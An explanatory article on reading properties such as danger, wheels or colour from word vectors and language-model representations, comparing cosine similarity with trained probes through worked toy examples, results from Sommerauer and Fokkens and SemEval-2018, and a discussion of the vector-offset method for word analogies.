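# Cosine similarity and trained classifiers as ways to read knowledge from language model representations

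## Similarity scores and trained classifiers as ways to read a vector

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. To calculate with language, it represents each word, sentence or point in a text as a list of numbers, called a vector. A vector used this way is called a representation. The numbers come from training, and nobody assigns a meaning to any single one. A person who looks at the 300 numbers in a vector for "tiger" sees nothing that has to do with tigers.

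Researchers have mostly used one of two methods to find out what information a representation contains. In the first, they compare vectors with a fixed similarity score, usually the cosine, to see, for example, which words are close to "tiger". In the second, they train a classifier, a small statistical model, on words labeled dangerous or harmless, so that it learns to predict the label from the vector. The two methods often give conflicting results for the same vectors, and it is not obvious which to trust.

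### Where the vectors come from

In the 1950s, linguists such as Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. *Embeddings*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". Someone who reads about ongchoi sautéed with garlic, over rice and in salty sauces, and who has seen the words "spinach" and "chard" in similar contexts, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

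The simplest way to turn a word into a vector is to count how often every other word appears near it, say within four words on either side. In Wikipedia text, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times. A word's vector is its row of counts, which has one entry for each word in the vocabulary and is mostly zeros.

Word2vec, a software package from 2013, produces much shorter vectors, usually of 50 to 1,000 numbers. Its skip-gram algorithm starts by giving every word a random vector, then works through the text. At "apricot jam", it takes "apricot" and "jam" as a real pair and matches "apricot" with a few random words, such as "aardvark", to make false pairs. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) introduced this method, called negative sampling. The algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that "apricot" fits better with "jam"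 and worse with "aardvark". It also pulls "peach" towards "jam", so "apricot" and "peach" end up close together even though the algorithm never compares them. The vector for "tiger" can reflect danger only through the words that people write near "tiger".

Word2vec and GloVe produce static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. "Mouse" has the same vector in a text about cats as in a text about computers. Later models such as BERT compute a new vector for the word in each sentence, called a contextual representation. Large language models have many layers and compute a vector at each layer for every word or piece of a word, so a researcher has to choose which vector to read. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether the LLaMA-2 models distinguish true statements from false ones. In the 13-billion-parameter version, they read the layer 15 vector at the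 punctuation mark that ends the statement. They chose it because replacing a false statement's vectors around that point with those from a true statement moved the model's output towards "true".

### The cosine, neighbours and centroids

The cosine starts from the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results:

v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_N w_N

The sum is large when both vectors have large values in the same positions. It also grows with the length of the vectors, and frequent words have long count vectors, so the cosine divides the lengths out:

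cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|), where |v| = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_N²)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which each word's vector holds its co-occurrence counts with "pie", "data" and "computer". The vector for "information" is (5, 3982, 3325), for "digital" (5, 1683, 1670) and for "cherry" (442, 8, 2). The cosine of "information" with "digital" is 0.996 and with "cherry" 0.018, although the "data" and "computer" counts for "information" are about twice those for "digital".

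A word's nearest neighbours are the words with the highest cosine to it. In one set of GloVe vectors, the closest words to "frog" are "frogs" and "toad". Cosine can also compare whole documents. *Vector Space Semantics*, a course chapter, applies it to word counts from 379 newspaper obituaries. The obituary closest to Miles Davis's is Sammy Davis Jr.'s (0.458), ahead of Thelonious Monk's (0.383) and Dizzy Gillespie's (0.382). The two Davises were both performers, and presumably both obituaries repeat the name Davis, but the cosine alone does not show how much either fact contributed.

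To ask about a property and not about one word, researchers average the vectors of the words known to have it. The average is the centroid:

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n) / n

They then rank other words by their cosine with c. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, use two centroids, c⁺ for the examples with the property and c⁻ for those without:

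score(x) = cos(x, c⁺) − cos(x, c⁻)

In all these versions, the formula fixes how each position contributes to the sum. Position 17, for example, adds v₁₇w₁₇ whether the question is about danger, colour or grammar.

### Classifiers that learn what to weigh

Logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, has one weight for each position and an extra constant b:

z = w · x + b, and P(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

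The second formula squeezes the score z into a probability between 0 and 1. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, explain, a positive weight makes a position evidence for the label, a negative weight makes it evidence against, and the size says how much it matters. Training finds the weights. The usual procedure starts them at zero, takes a labelled example with label y (1 or 0) and predicted probability p, and changes each weight by a small step η:

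w_j ← w_j − η (p − y) x_j

Repeating this over the examples lowers the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], a penalty that is small when the classifier gives the right label a high probability. A position that doesn't help tell the labels apart ends up with little weight.

Unlike cosine similarity, a trained classifier can ignore most of a vector. The arithmetic is otherwise much alike. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a learned weight vector works as a template for its class, since the dot product with it is itself a measure of similarity. A classifier learns this template from training data, whereas cosine similarity uses another representation as the template.

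Difference of means lies somewhere in between. It uses labels, but only to compute two centroids, and takes the direction from one to the other. In the notation of Marks and Tegmark:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and P(label = 1) = σ(θ · x)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the centroids of the two classes and σ is the squeezing function above. Marks and Tegmark proposed difference of means because logistic regression can miss the direction a researcher wants. If the direction for truth is not quite at a right angle to the direction for some unrelated feature, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel that feature. This improves the classification but moves the weights off the truth direction. To classify new data of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark add such a tilt on purpose, using the formula σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors vary within each class. In their tests, difference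 of means classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and the directions it found had more effect on the model's output.

A classifier that reads a property from a model's internal vectors is called a probe. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the idea to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on static word vectors. Researchers commonly take a high probe score as a sign that the vectors encode the property, and a low score as a sign that they do not, or not in a usable form. Belinkov's main reservation is that the probe and the model are trained separately. A probe may therefore detect a property that the model does not use in its own predictions, so showing that the model uses a property requires different evidence from showing that its vectors encode it.

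### Scoring the answers

The share of correct answers is a poor measure when a property is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a certain company's pies. A classifier that rejects every tweet is right 99.99% of the time and finds none of the 100. Precision and recall avoid this:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

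F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ranges from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two, so a method cannot get a good F1 by accepting everything.

F1 requires a cut-off: how many neighbours count as dangerous, or how high a probability. AUC, short for area under the curve, needs only the ranking. It pairs each of the n⁺ positive examples with each of the n⁻ negative ones:

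AUC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + half of the ties) / (n⁺ × n⁻)

Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. For either measure, researchers test on examples they kept out of training. When labelled words are scarce, they often leave out one word at a time, train on the rest, and test on that word.

### Tiger, zebra, rifle, spoon

The idea for this example comes from *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (Sommerauer and Fokkens, 2018). Suppose word vectors have three numbers and, unlike in a real model, each number has a plain meaning: animal, hand-held object, danger. Tiger is (4, 0, 1), zebra (4, 0, −1), rifle (0, 4, 1) and spoon (0, 4, −1). Each vector has length √17.

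The third number in each vector records danger without error, so a classifier with the weights (0, 0, 1) separates the dangerous words from the harmless ones perfectly. Logistic regression would find those weights. When a flat boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression settles on the one with the widest margin, as Marks and Tegmark note, and here that boundary is perpendicular to the danger axis. Cosine similarity barely reflects danger in these vectors. The cosine of tiger and zebra is (16 − 1)/17, or 0.88, while that of tiger and rifle is 1/17, or 0.06. Someone who looked only at nearest neighbours would conclude that the vectors distinguish animals from objects but hold almost no information about danger.

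The cosine can still find danger in these vectors when words are compared with the centroid of tiger and rifle, (2, 2, 1). The animal and object numbers in this centroid are equal, so neither kind of word gets an advantage, and both dangerous words score 0.73 while both harmless ones score 0.57. Adding two more weapons with the same vector as rifle moves the centroid of the four dangerous words to (1, 3, 1), and spoon then ranks above tiger.

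| Word | Vector | Score with weights (0, 0, 1) | Cosine with (2, 2, 1) | Cosine with (1, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | (4, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| rifle | (0, 4, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| zebra | (4, 0, −1) | −1 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| spoon | (0, 4, −1) | −1 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The AUC over these four words is 1 with the balanced centroid. It drops to 0.75 with the weapon-heavy one because tiger scores below spoon in one of the four pairs. If the two top-ranked words are classified as dangerous, F1 falls from 1 to 0.5. Both cases use the same word vectors and cosine measure, and differ only in the examples used to compute the centroid.

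The other methods that rely on averages have the same problem. The difference of means between the weapon-heavy list and a harmless list of zebra and spoon is (−1, 1, 2), which gives spoon a score of 2 and tiger −2. The score with two centroids also puts spoon above tiger, at 0.08 and −0.20. Both methods work if the harmless list is lopsided in the same way, with three spoon-like words to one zebra, because the extra objects then cancel out. Logistic regression gets the words right even with the lopsided list, because extra copies of rifle do not move the boundary with the widest margin.

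Subtracting the average of all the vectors before taking cosines also changes the scores. The average of the four words is (2, 2, 0). Subtracting it turns the balanced centroid into (0, 0, 1), the danger direction itself, and the scores become 0.33 for the dangerous words and −0.33 for the harmless ones. The lopsided centroid still fails after this step. Subtracting the average can have a large effect in real models. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that the average cosine among the centroids of automatically formed groups of vectors in Pythia-160m, a small language model, fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after this step. A cosine of 0.36 between two such centroids before subtraction is therefore typical in that model and isn't evidence that the groups share a meaning. Rescaling one of the dimensions would also change the cosines.

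A cosine test can therefore fail because of the list of examples, the choice of centroid or the treatment of the average, as well as the cosine measure itself. A fair comparison with a classifier requires checking whether a better set-up would have narrowed the gap.

### Three readings of a gap

If the classifier succeeds, the similarity method fails, and the set-up was reasonable, the vectors may contain the fact even though their cosine does not reveal it, as with tiger and rifle. Sommerauer and Fokkens built their experiment around this inference. They expected both methods to do well on a property that goes along with general similarity, such as being an animal, and neither to do well on a property that leaves no trace in text. They took success by the classifier alone as a sign that the vectors capture the property.

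But the classifier may be using a shortcut, some other feature of the vectors that happens to go with the labels in this dataset. If every dangerous word in the training list is a weapon and every harmless one an animal, a classifier can score perfectly by telling objects from animals. Such shortcuts are a concern with large models. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect harmful prompts from the internal vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models. One probe scored 99.6% on data like its training data, but 29.5% and 34.2% on two other collections of harmful prompts. The drop suggests that the probe had learned the wording or topics of one dataset rather than harmfulness in general. Testing on examples from elsewhere can expose a shortcut, and so can training on lists that mix the categories.

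The classifier may also have learned the fact from its labels, with the vectors contributing little beyond telling one item from another. A linear classifier can fit fourteen of the sixteen ways to assign two labels to tiger, zebra, rifle and spoon, including some that correspond to no property at all. With 300 numbers per word, it can fit almost any labelling of 301 words. Memorising labels doesn't help with a word the classifier has never seen, but it does help when the same words appear in the training and test examples, because the classifier can recognise "tiger" and repeat its label. Larger classifiers make the problem worse. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists among the concerns about them that a high score may come from the classifier itself having learned the task. One check is to give the words random labels and see how well the classifier does on those.

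## Whether word vectors record that tigers are dangerous

Sommerauer and Fokkens tested the tiger and zebra question on real word vectors. They looked for eleven properties, including "is dangerous", "has wheels" and "is yellow", using both cosine similarity and trained classifiers. They would conclude that the vectors encode a property if only the classifiers found it, and would take failure by both methods as weaker evidence that the vectors do not encode it.

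They also predicted that the classifiers would detect whether a thing is dangerous, kills or is used in cooking, but not whether it is black, red, yellow or made of wood. For "has wheels" and "is found in seas" they answered "possibly". They reasoned that the words near a thing's name mostly reflect what the thing does and what people do with it. People writing about a rifle or a tiger often have reason to mention shooting or attacking, but they have less reason to write that a banana is yellow, because the colour rarely affects what happens.

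### Where the labels came from

The test needs words for things that have a property and words for things that lack it. Psychologists collect this information, called property norms, by showing people a word and asking them to write down what the thing is like. *An analysis of property inference methods* (Rosenfeld and Erk, 2022) gives an example from one widely used set, in which 19 of the 30 people who saw the word "knife" wrote that it is a utensil, 14 that it is dangerous and 11 that it is a weapon.

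Sommerauer and Fokkens used the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) norms, which cover 638 concepts. Thirty people described each concept by completing phrases that began with words such as "is", "has", "does" or "made of". The published set keeps every property that at least two people gave for a concept.

The norms record the properties that came to people's minds, so a missing property is little evidence that a concept lacks it. For example, people described a falcon as a bird but not as an animal. Sommerauer and Fokkens therefore looked for properties that imply or exclude one another. Anything that is a bird is an animal, and anything that is food almost certainly has no wheels. They checked the resulting lists by hand.

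This gave them reliable negative examples, but only of a few kinds. The words without wheels were nearly all foods, animals and plants, so a classifier could do well by recognising vehicles. To get harder cases, they asked crowd workers whether a property applied to a word: "yes", "mostly", "possibly" or "no". A method had wrongly accepted many of these words in a trial run. Others were neighbours of the property's centroid or of a few starting words, which for "has wheels" were car, sledge and ship. Sommerauer and Fokkens used "yes" and "mostly" as positive examples and "no" as negative, dropped the "possibly" cases, and settled disagreements themselves.

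### The two methods

Sommerauer and Fokkens used word2vec vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News text. For most properties, they tested by leaving out one word at a time.

The cosine method used the centroid of the remaining positive examples and the n words closest to it. The left-out word counted as having the property if it was among those n words. The values of n ranged from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100, and the reported result for each property used the value that worked best. Choosing n by the final score gives the cosine method a small unfair advantage.

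One classifier was logistic regression with the software's default settings. Drozd and colleagues had already used logistic regression on word analogies. The other was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 nodes. Unlike logistic regression, a network can respond to combinations of the numbers in a word vector. The network's result depends partly on its random starting weights, so it was run more than once.

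The table gives the F1 scores on the extended word lists. The last column gives the F1 of a classifier that outputs yes for every word, and was calculated for this report from Sommerauer and Fokkens's word counts.

| Property | Words with / without it | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
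| kills | 101 / 69 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| found in seas | 83 / 72 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| black | 42 / 89 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| red | 29 / 80 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Most of these results fit the predictions. Things with wheels are mostly vehicles, which resemble one another, and both methods find them. Dangerous things are a mixed group, and the classifier does much better than the centroid. Red and yellow score low with either method. "Made of wood" and "black" go against the predictions, since logistic regression finds both.

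An earlier run on the original norms supports the idea that the cosine method depends on resemblance. For each property, Sommerauer and Fokkens averaged the cosines between all pairs of words that have it. The averages ranged from 0.15 for heavy things to 0.55 for things that make music. Their rank correlation with F1 was 0.72 for nearest neighbours, 0.52 for logistic regression and 0.59 for the network, so the classifiers depend less on resemblance but still depend on it considerably.

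### What always answering yes would score

Most of the words on the danger list are dangerous, so a classifier that ignored the vectors and always answered yes would do rather well. With P positive and N negative words, its precision is P/(P + N) and its recall is 1, which gives

F1 = 2P / (2P + N)

Always answering yes scores 354/458, or 0.77, for danger and 284/345, or 0.82, for cooking. The classifier's 0.88 on danger is therefore 0.11 above a baseline that uses no vectors, and the cosine method's 0.58 is well below it. Always answering yes beats the cosine method on seven of the nine properties in the table.

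There is good reason to suspect that the method does worse than a constant answer because its cut-off is badly placed. The largest word list has 428 words, but n goes up to 1,000, so the neighbours must come from the model's whole vocabulary. A cooking word could therefore be closer to the centroid than every non-cooking word on the list and still count as a miss, because a thousand other words in the vocabulary are closer. The F1 of 0.29 implies that the method found only about 24 to 34 of the 142 cooking words, however many wrong words it accepted, so cooking words evidently do not cluster closely around their centroid. The F1 doesn't show whether cosine similarity ranks them above the other words on the list, but an AUC would have.

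Comparing F1 scores also somewhat favors always answering yes over the classifier, because F1 doesn't count negative words correctly rejected. An F1 of 0.88 on the danger list means logistic regression got between 82% and 87% of the 281 words right, while always answering yes gets 63% right. So the classifier did learn something from the vectors, though less than 0.88 first suggests.

The baseline also changes how the properties compare. Logistic regression covers 47% of the distance between the constant answer and a perfect score on danger, 33% on killing, 51% on black and only 10% on yellow. The neural network, however, scored 0.64 on yellow, which is 39% of the distance, though that number is unreliable because there are just 24 yellow words. Even so, it is hard to see a clear division between useful properties and visual ones in these results.

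The size of the danger gap also depends heavily on the word list. On the original norms, where any concept without the property listed counted as a negative example, nearest neighbours scored 0.53 on danger and logistic regression scored 0.57. Nearest neighbours were ahead by 0.34 to 0.13 for red and by 0.22 to zero for yellow. The later test used the same word2vec vectors, but its labels were cleaner and its share of positive words was probably much higher. Wrong negative labels hurt a classifier trained on them, and a classifier trained on very few positive examples tends to label words negative. With the original list, Sommerauer and Fokkens's rule would have led to a different conclusion about danger.

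### Animals, food and other shortcuts

Sommerauer and Fokkens do not trust the classifier's score of 0.84 for "made of wood", because a large share of the negative examples were animals and food. The classifier could score well by picking out objects. The examples for "black" were biased the other way, with many animals among the positives. This is the shortcut from the invented example of weapons and animals, occurring in real data.

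The classifier for danger may also have learned categories as a shortcut. For danger, killing and living in the sea, there were enough crowd judgments to test this on separate lists in which the categories were better mixed. A classifier that had only learned categories should do much worse on these lists. Logistic regression went from 0.88 to 0.86 on danger, from 0.83 to 0.82 on killing and from 0.97 to 0.94 on seas. Always giving the same answer would score 0.76, 0.73 and 0.77. There was no such list for wood, black or cooking, so the 0.98 for cooking, the most impressive result in the table, was not checked this way.

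The results for individual words are more persuasive than the averages. On the crowd list for danger, the centroid method accepted mostly weapons and no animals. The classifiers accepted rhinoceros and rejected giraffe and zebra. They also accepted meth, cocaine and oxycodone, which are far from the centroid of dangerous things. Every classifier accepted hepatitis C, but only logistic regression accepted allergy. The neural network rejected screwdriver, imitation pistol and imitation handgun, although a classifier that only detected weapons would probably have accepted at least the last two. On the list for wheels, the classifiers accepted unicycle and ambulance and rejected sled.

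Sommerauer and Fokkens selected these cases and do not report how many similar cases the classifiers got wrong. But a classifier that had learned only to separate weapons from animals could not have told the rhinoceros from the zebra. The vectors therefore seem to encode danger, and such pairs support that conclusion more than the difference between 0.58 and 0.88 does.

Results were weaker for words with two meanings, such as "chicken", "rabbit" and "turkey", which can each refer to an animal or to food. Sommerauer and Fokkens expected the vector for such a word to reflect both uses and a classifier to find both, even if the vector was closer to one group overall. They trained on words with a single meaning and tested on a list that included the ambiguous ones. Logistic regression scored 0.88 for "is an animal" and 0.36 for "is food", while nearest neighbours scored 0.52 and zero. Always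 answering yes would have scored 0.79 on either. When they inspected the answers, they found that the classifiers had recognised only the dominant meaning of each word.

They counted this as evidence against their hypothesis, but the vectors may still contain the second meaning. Each training word named either a food or an animal, never both, so a classifier for food could do well by treating every sign of an animal as evidence against food. That rule is wrong for "chicken", which is both, and the same vectors might have given a better result if the training list had included some edible animals.

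### What the cosine method lacked

Like the cut-off, a difference in training data weakens the comparison. Logistic regression learned from positive and negative examples, whereas the centroid came from positive examples alone. The gap between their scores therefore reflects both the use of cosine and the lack of negative examples. Sommerauer and Fokkens planned a follow-up with a classifier whose only input is a word's cosine with the centroid, which would have helped to separate these effects. Scoring words against two centroids, one for each class, would also let the cosine method use the negative examples.

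A similarity method also doesn't need a centroid. Rosenfeld and Erk describe one that the psychologists Johns and Jones proposed in 2012 as a model of how people learn words. To predict a property for a new word e, it adds up the property's values v(c) for all known words c, weighted by their cosine with e:

v(e) = Σ v(c) · cos(c, e)^λ

With a large λ, only the most similar words matter. "Rhinoceros" could then get a high danger score from "tiger" and "lion", even if nine tenths of the dangerous words on the list were weapons. Like the centroid method, this method uses the whole vector with no learned weights, but it can handle a property whose words form several separate groups. Label propagation performed best in Rosenfeld and Erk's comparison of ways to predict properties. It uses both similarity and labels, passing labels from known words to similar unknown ones.

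Other uses of the same cosines may still succeed when the centroid method fails, so its failure is weak evidence about cosine similarity in general.

### A competition in which cosine won

SemEval-2018 Task 10, a competition from the same year, produced the opposite ranking. Each item had two things and an attribute, and the task was to decide whether the attribute applies to the first thing but not the second. "Apple, banana, red" is a positive example. The organisers took the positive examples from property norms and chose the second thing from the 100 nearest neighbours of the first, so overall similarity was of limited help.

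Zhang and Carpuat (2018), in *UMD at SemEval-2018 Task 10*, entered a support vector machine, a classifier that in their version can draw curved boundaries. Its inputs were differences between the GloVe vectors of the things and of the attribute. It reached an F-score of 0.60. A much simpler method, which they had built first, did better. For things w₁ and w₂ and attribute d, it answers yes if

cos(w₁, d) − cos(w₂, d) > t₁ and cos(w₁, d) > t₂

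where t₁ and t₂ are two thresholds set on the training data. This scored 0.65. When they gave the support vector machine a handful of cosines as input instead of the raw vectors, it scored 0.67. Cosines plus some of the raw vectors scored 0.66 or less.

The raw-vector classifier scored 0.93 to 0.97 in development, on examples held back from its training data, but 0.60 on the test. Zhang and Carpuat attributed the drop to overfitting. The held-back examples shared their attributes with the training data, while the test used mostly different ones, and a classifier given the vector for "red" can learn the usual answer for "red". They tried to rule this out by separating the attributes in development as well, and saw little change. However, the scores they report for that check come from classifiers that used only cosines, and a cosine does not reveal which attribute it came from, so memorised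 attributes remain a plausible explanation for the drop.

Sommerauer and Fokkens also took part in the competition, using the same Google News vectors as in their study of danger. *Meaning space at SemEval-2018 Task 10* (Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen, 2018) reports that checking which thing has the higher cosine with the attribute scored 0.64. Another method subtracted one thing's vector from the other's, took the cosine of the result with the attribute, and gave that number to a small neural network to make the decision, which scored 0.46. Because the network received only one number, its score is weak evidence about classifiers that receive whole vectors. Adding dictionary definitions to the plain cosine method raised the score to 0.69, which put the team fifth of 13 ranks.

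A difference between this task and reading off danger explains much of the reversal. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained a separate classifier for each property, with up to a few hundred labelled words. Weights learned for danger are of no use for "pink". In the competition, one classifier had to handle attributes that were missing from its training data, so it needed a general rule for whether a thing and an attribute go together. The cosine between their vectors already works fairly well as such a rule, and the classifiers failed to learn a better one from the raw numbers.

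The competition results also cast doubt on the claim that word vectors don't record colour. Sommerauer and colleagues had expected colour and size to be among the hardest attributes to detect, but plain cosine similarity detected both accurately. They suggest that colour words occur alongside words for many different things, so the vectors for colour words end up close to the vectors for those things. The centroid of the vectors for yellow things, such as bananas and taxis, need not be close to the vector for any one of them, so the vector for the word "yellow" may be a better point of comparison.

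### The same properties in large language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that read properties from the internal vectors of large language models do not show a clear split between perceptual and functional properties. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) trained a logistic regression probe for each of 278 attributes on 1,854 kinds of object. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each attribute is a common trait of each object, which largely removed the problem of missing labels and raised the number of objects labelled dangerous from 121 to 299. Labelling every object dangerous would score only 0.28, because most of the objects are harmless.

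Their scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, minus what a probe would get by guessing yes as often as the attribute usually occurs. For vectors from Gemma, a Google language model with two billion parameters, the probe scored 51.0 on "is dangerous" and 49.7 on "made of wood". These scores are nearly equal, although Sommerauer and Fokkens expected to find the first property and miss the second. Across all attributes, Gemma averaged 49.8 and GloVe's static vectors 39.1. The easiest kinds of attribute to detect were category membership, visible motion and taste, the last two of which are perceptual.

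The probe can still rely on an object's category instead of the attribute itself, though. Things that taste sweet are all foods, and many of the attributes about motion apply only to animals. Oneata and colleagues measured how far the objects with each attribute fall into a single broad category, and correlated this with the probe's score. The correlation was 0.54 for Gemma and 0.56 for GloVe, so the larger model's scores follow the categories about as closely as GloVe's. Swin-V2, which learned from images without text or labels, scored 38.7 on danger and 46.1 on wood. A probe can evidently predict much of the danger label from how things look or what category they belong to, and only Gemma's 12-point lead would need another explanation.

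Newer models also offer so many vectors to choose from that it is riskier to conclude a property is absent when no method finds it. Oneata and colleagues' average score for Gemma was 18.8 when they gave the model a word on its own and read its input layer, but 49.8 when they averaged over ten sentences and the upper half of the layers. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, trained classifiers on 20 of the CSLB properties using Llama 3.2, a Meta model with three billion parameters. The classifiers worked best in layers 2 to 7 of 28, after which accuracy fell until near the end.

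Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, found a similar dependence in ten models of up to 32 billion parameters. They predicted 58 features of words, 13 of them sensory or motor, such as how strongly people experience a thing by smell or by moving a foot. Vectors from sentences gave better predictions than vectors of isolated words for every feature, and the last layer was never the best. Tikhomirova and Wulff warn that a low score shows only that a linear probe reads the feature poorly, and that the model may still encode it in another form. The same caution applies to yellow in word2vec, where the neural network did much better than logistic regression.

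Knowledge of colour is hard to test even in models that take images as input, because a probe for a banana's typical colour may just be responding to yellow pixels. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) addresses this by checking its probes on altered images.

Language models do somewhat worse on perceptual properties in what they write, as opposed to what a probe can read. *COMPS* (2022) tested 22 models on sentences that ascribe properties to things. The highest accuracy was 71% for category membership, 57% for functional properties, 50% for visual properties and 43% for other perceptual properties. But it was only 48% for encyclopedic facts, which are not perceptual, and the study calls the gap small. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, later models may also be poor at rating how strongly an isolated word relates to the senses or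 to movement, although training on some of the human ratings helps considerably.

How closely a model's answers match people's depends on how researchers ask the question. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, taste and emotion. The best model's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. The models also freely listed properties of abstract words such as "justice", as participants in a norms study do. In that task, no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the human ceiling was above 0.9. The models relied on word associations and mentioned feelings too rarely. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features in Gemma models that track dimensions such as the sensory and the social. When they artificially strengthened one of these features,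 the model listed more properties of the matching kind.

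## Word analogies solved by vector arithmetic and by a classifier

Danger and colour are properties of a single thing. Researchers usually use analogies to test whether vectors also record relations between two words, such as a country and its capital. The standard example is "man is to woman as king is to what?" In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who developed word2vec, showed that simple arithmetic can often find the answer. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to the vector for "queen".

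Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, in *Parallelograms revisited*, trace the idea to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed in 1973 that people solve analogies by completing a parallelogram in a space of meanings, and found that this worked well for a small set of animal words.

### The offset method and its test sets

An analogy has the form a : a\* :: b : ?, for example man : woman :: king : ?. The offset method answers with the word x, out of the whole vocabulary, that has the highest value of

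cos(x, a\* − a + b)

The offset is the difference a\* − a. If "woman" differs from "man" in exactly the way "queen" differs from "king", adding the offset to the vector for "king" gives the vector for "queen". Otherwise the sum falls between word vectors, and the answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it.

Mikolov and colleagues published 19,544 word analogy questions, now known as the Google test set. Its 14 categories include capitals, currencies, plurals and comparatives. In 2014, GloVe's developers reported 75.6% accuracy on it. A random guess from a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words is almost never right, so researchers took such scores as evidence that word vectors encode relations as consistent offsets.

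The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), from 2016, is harder and better balanced than the Google set. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The relations are divided equally among four types: inflection (student : students), derivation (mad : madness), lexical relations such as synonyms and opposites (sofa : couch), and encyclopaedic knowledge (Athens : Greece). GloVe scored 80.4% on the Google set but 28.5% on BATS.

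### What the nearest neighbour gets right by itself

The usual version of the test bars a, a\* and b from being the answer. Without this rule, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" usually gives "king". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tried the Google questions on word2vec vectors without the rule and found that the closest word to a\* − a + b was b in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%.

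A little algebra shows how similar two offsets have to be for the method to work without the rule. If all word vectors have length 1, the right answer b\* beats b only when

(a\* − a) · (b\* − b) > 1 − cos(b, b\*)

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of b\* − b, so two offsets of equal length must point within 60° of each other. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) breaks the score down similarly and concludes that the offsets in these tests are not similar enough for the arithmetic to work.

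Once b is excluded as a candidate, the offset method often returns b's nearest neighbour, which may happen to be right. Linzen measured this with a baseline that ignores a and a\* and returns the word closest to b. It got 70% of the plurals right, since "bananas" is close to "banana". Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45% of them right. Over the whole test set, the offset method scored 60%, the nearest neighbour 24%, and a baseline that ignores only a 31%. The offset therefore helps, but in some categories much less than the raw scores suggest.

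Linzen also reversed the questions. A consistent offset should work as well from state to city as from city to state, but accuracy on American cities fell from 69% to 17%. Many cities share a state, so a single offset can't lead from the state back to all of them. But accuracy also fell on well-known capitals, from 90% to 53%, and shared answers can't explain that drop because each country has one capital.

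Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same weaknesses on BATS. With GloVe vectors, the offset method scored 26.1% when the query words were excluded as answers, as is usual, and 6.0% when they were allowed. It got 77.3% right when the cosine between b and b\* was between 0.7 and 0.8, but only 4.1% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. They also tried to get "remarry" from "marry" using ten different example pairs, such as tell : retell and apply : reapply. Only apply : reapply gave the right answer, while the others gave words like "marries", "marrying" and "fiancée". The vectors for "marry" and "remarry" were the same each time, so the offsets must have differed between example pairs.

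The exclusion rule can also make a question impossible to answer correctly. If the example is snow : white and the question is about sugar, the correct answer is "white", which the rule excludes.

People's analogies also follow similarity to some extent. Peterson and colleagues found that the parallelogram rule predicts the most common human answers fairly well, but a nearest-neighbour rule generally predicts the full range of answers better.

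### From one example pair to fifty

*Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) attributes much of the offset method's failures to its use of a single example. Queen is also a rock band, so the vectors for "queen" and "king" differ by more than gender. The paper compares the offset method with two methods that learn from many pairs.

The first of these averages the offsets. If μ\_t is the centroid of the target words (say, the capitals) and μ\_s the centroid of the source words (the countries), the answer is the word x with the highest value of

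cos(x, b + μ\_t − μ\_s)

The term μ\_t − μ\_s is the difference of means.

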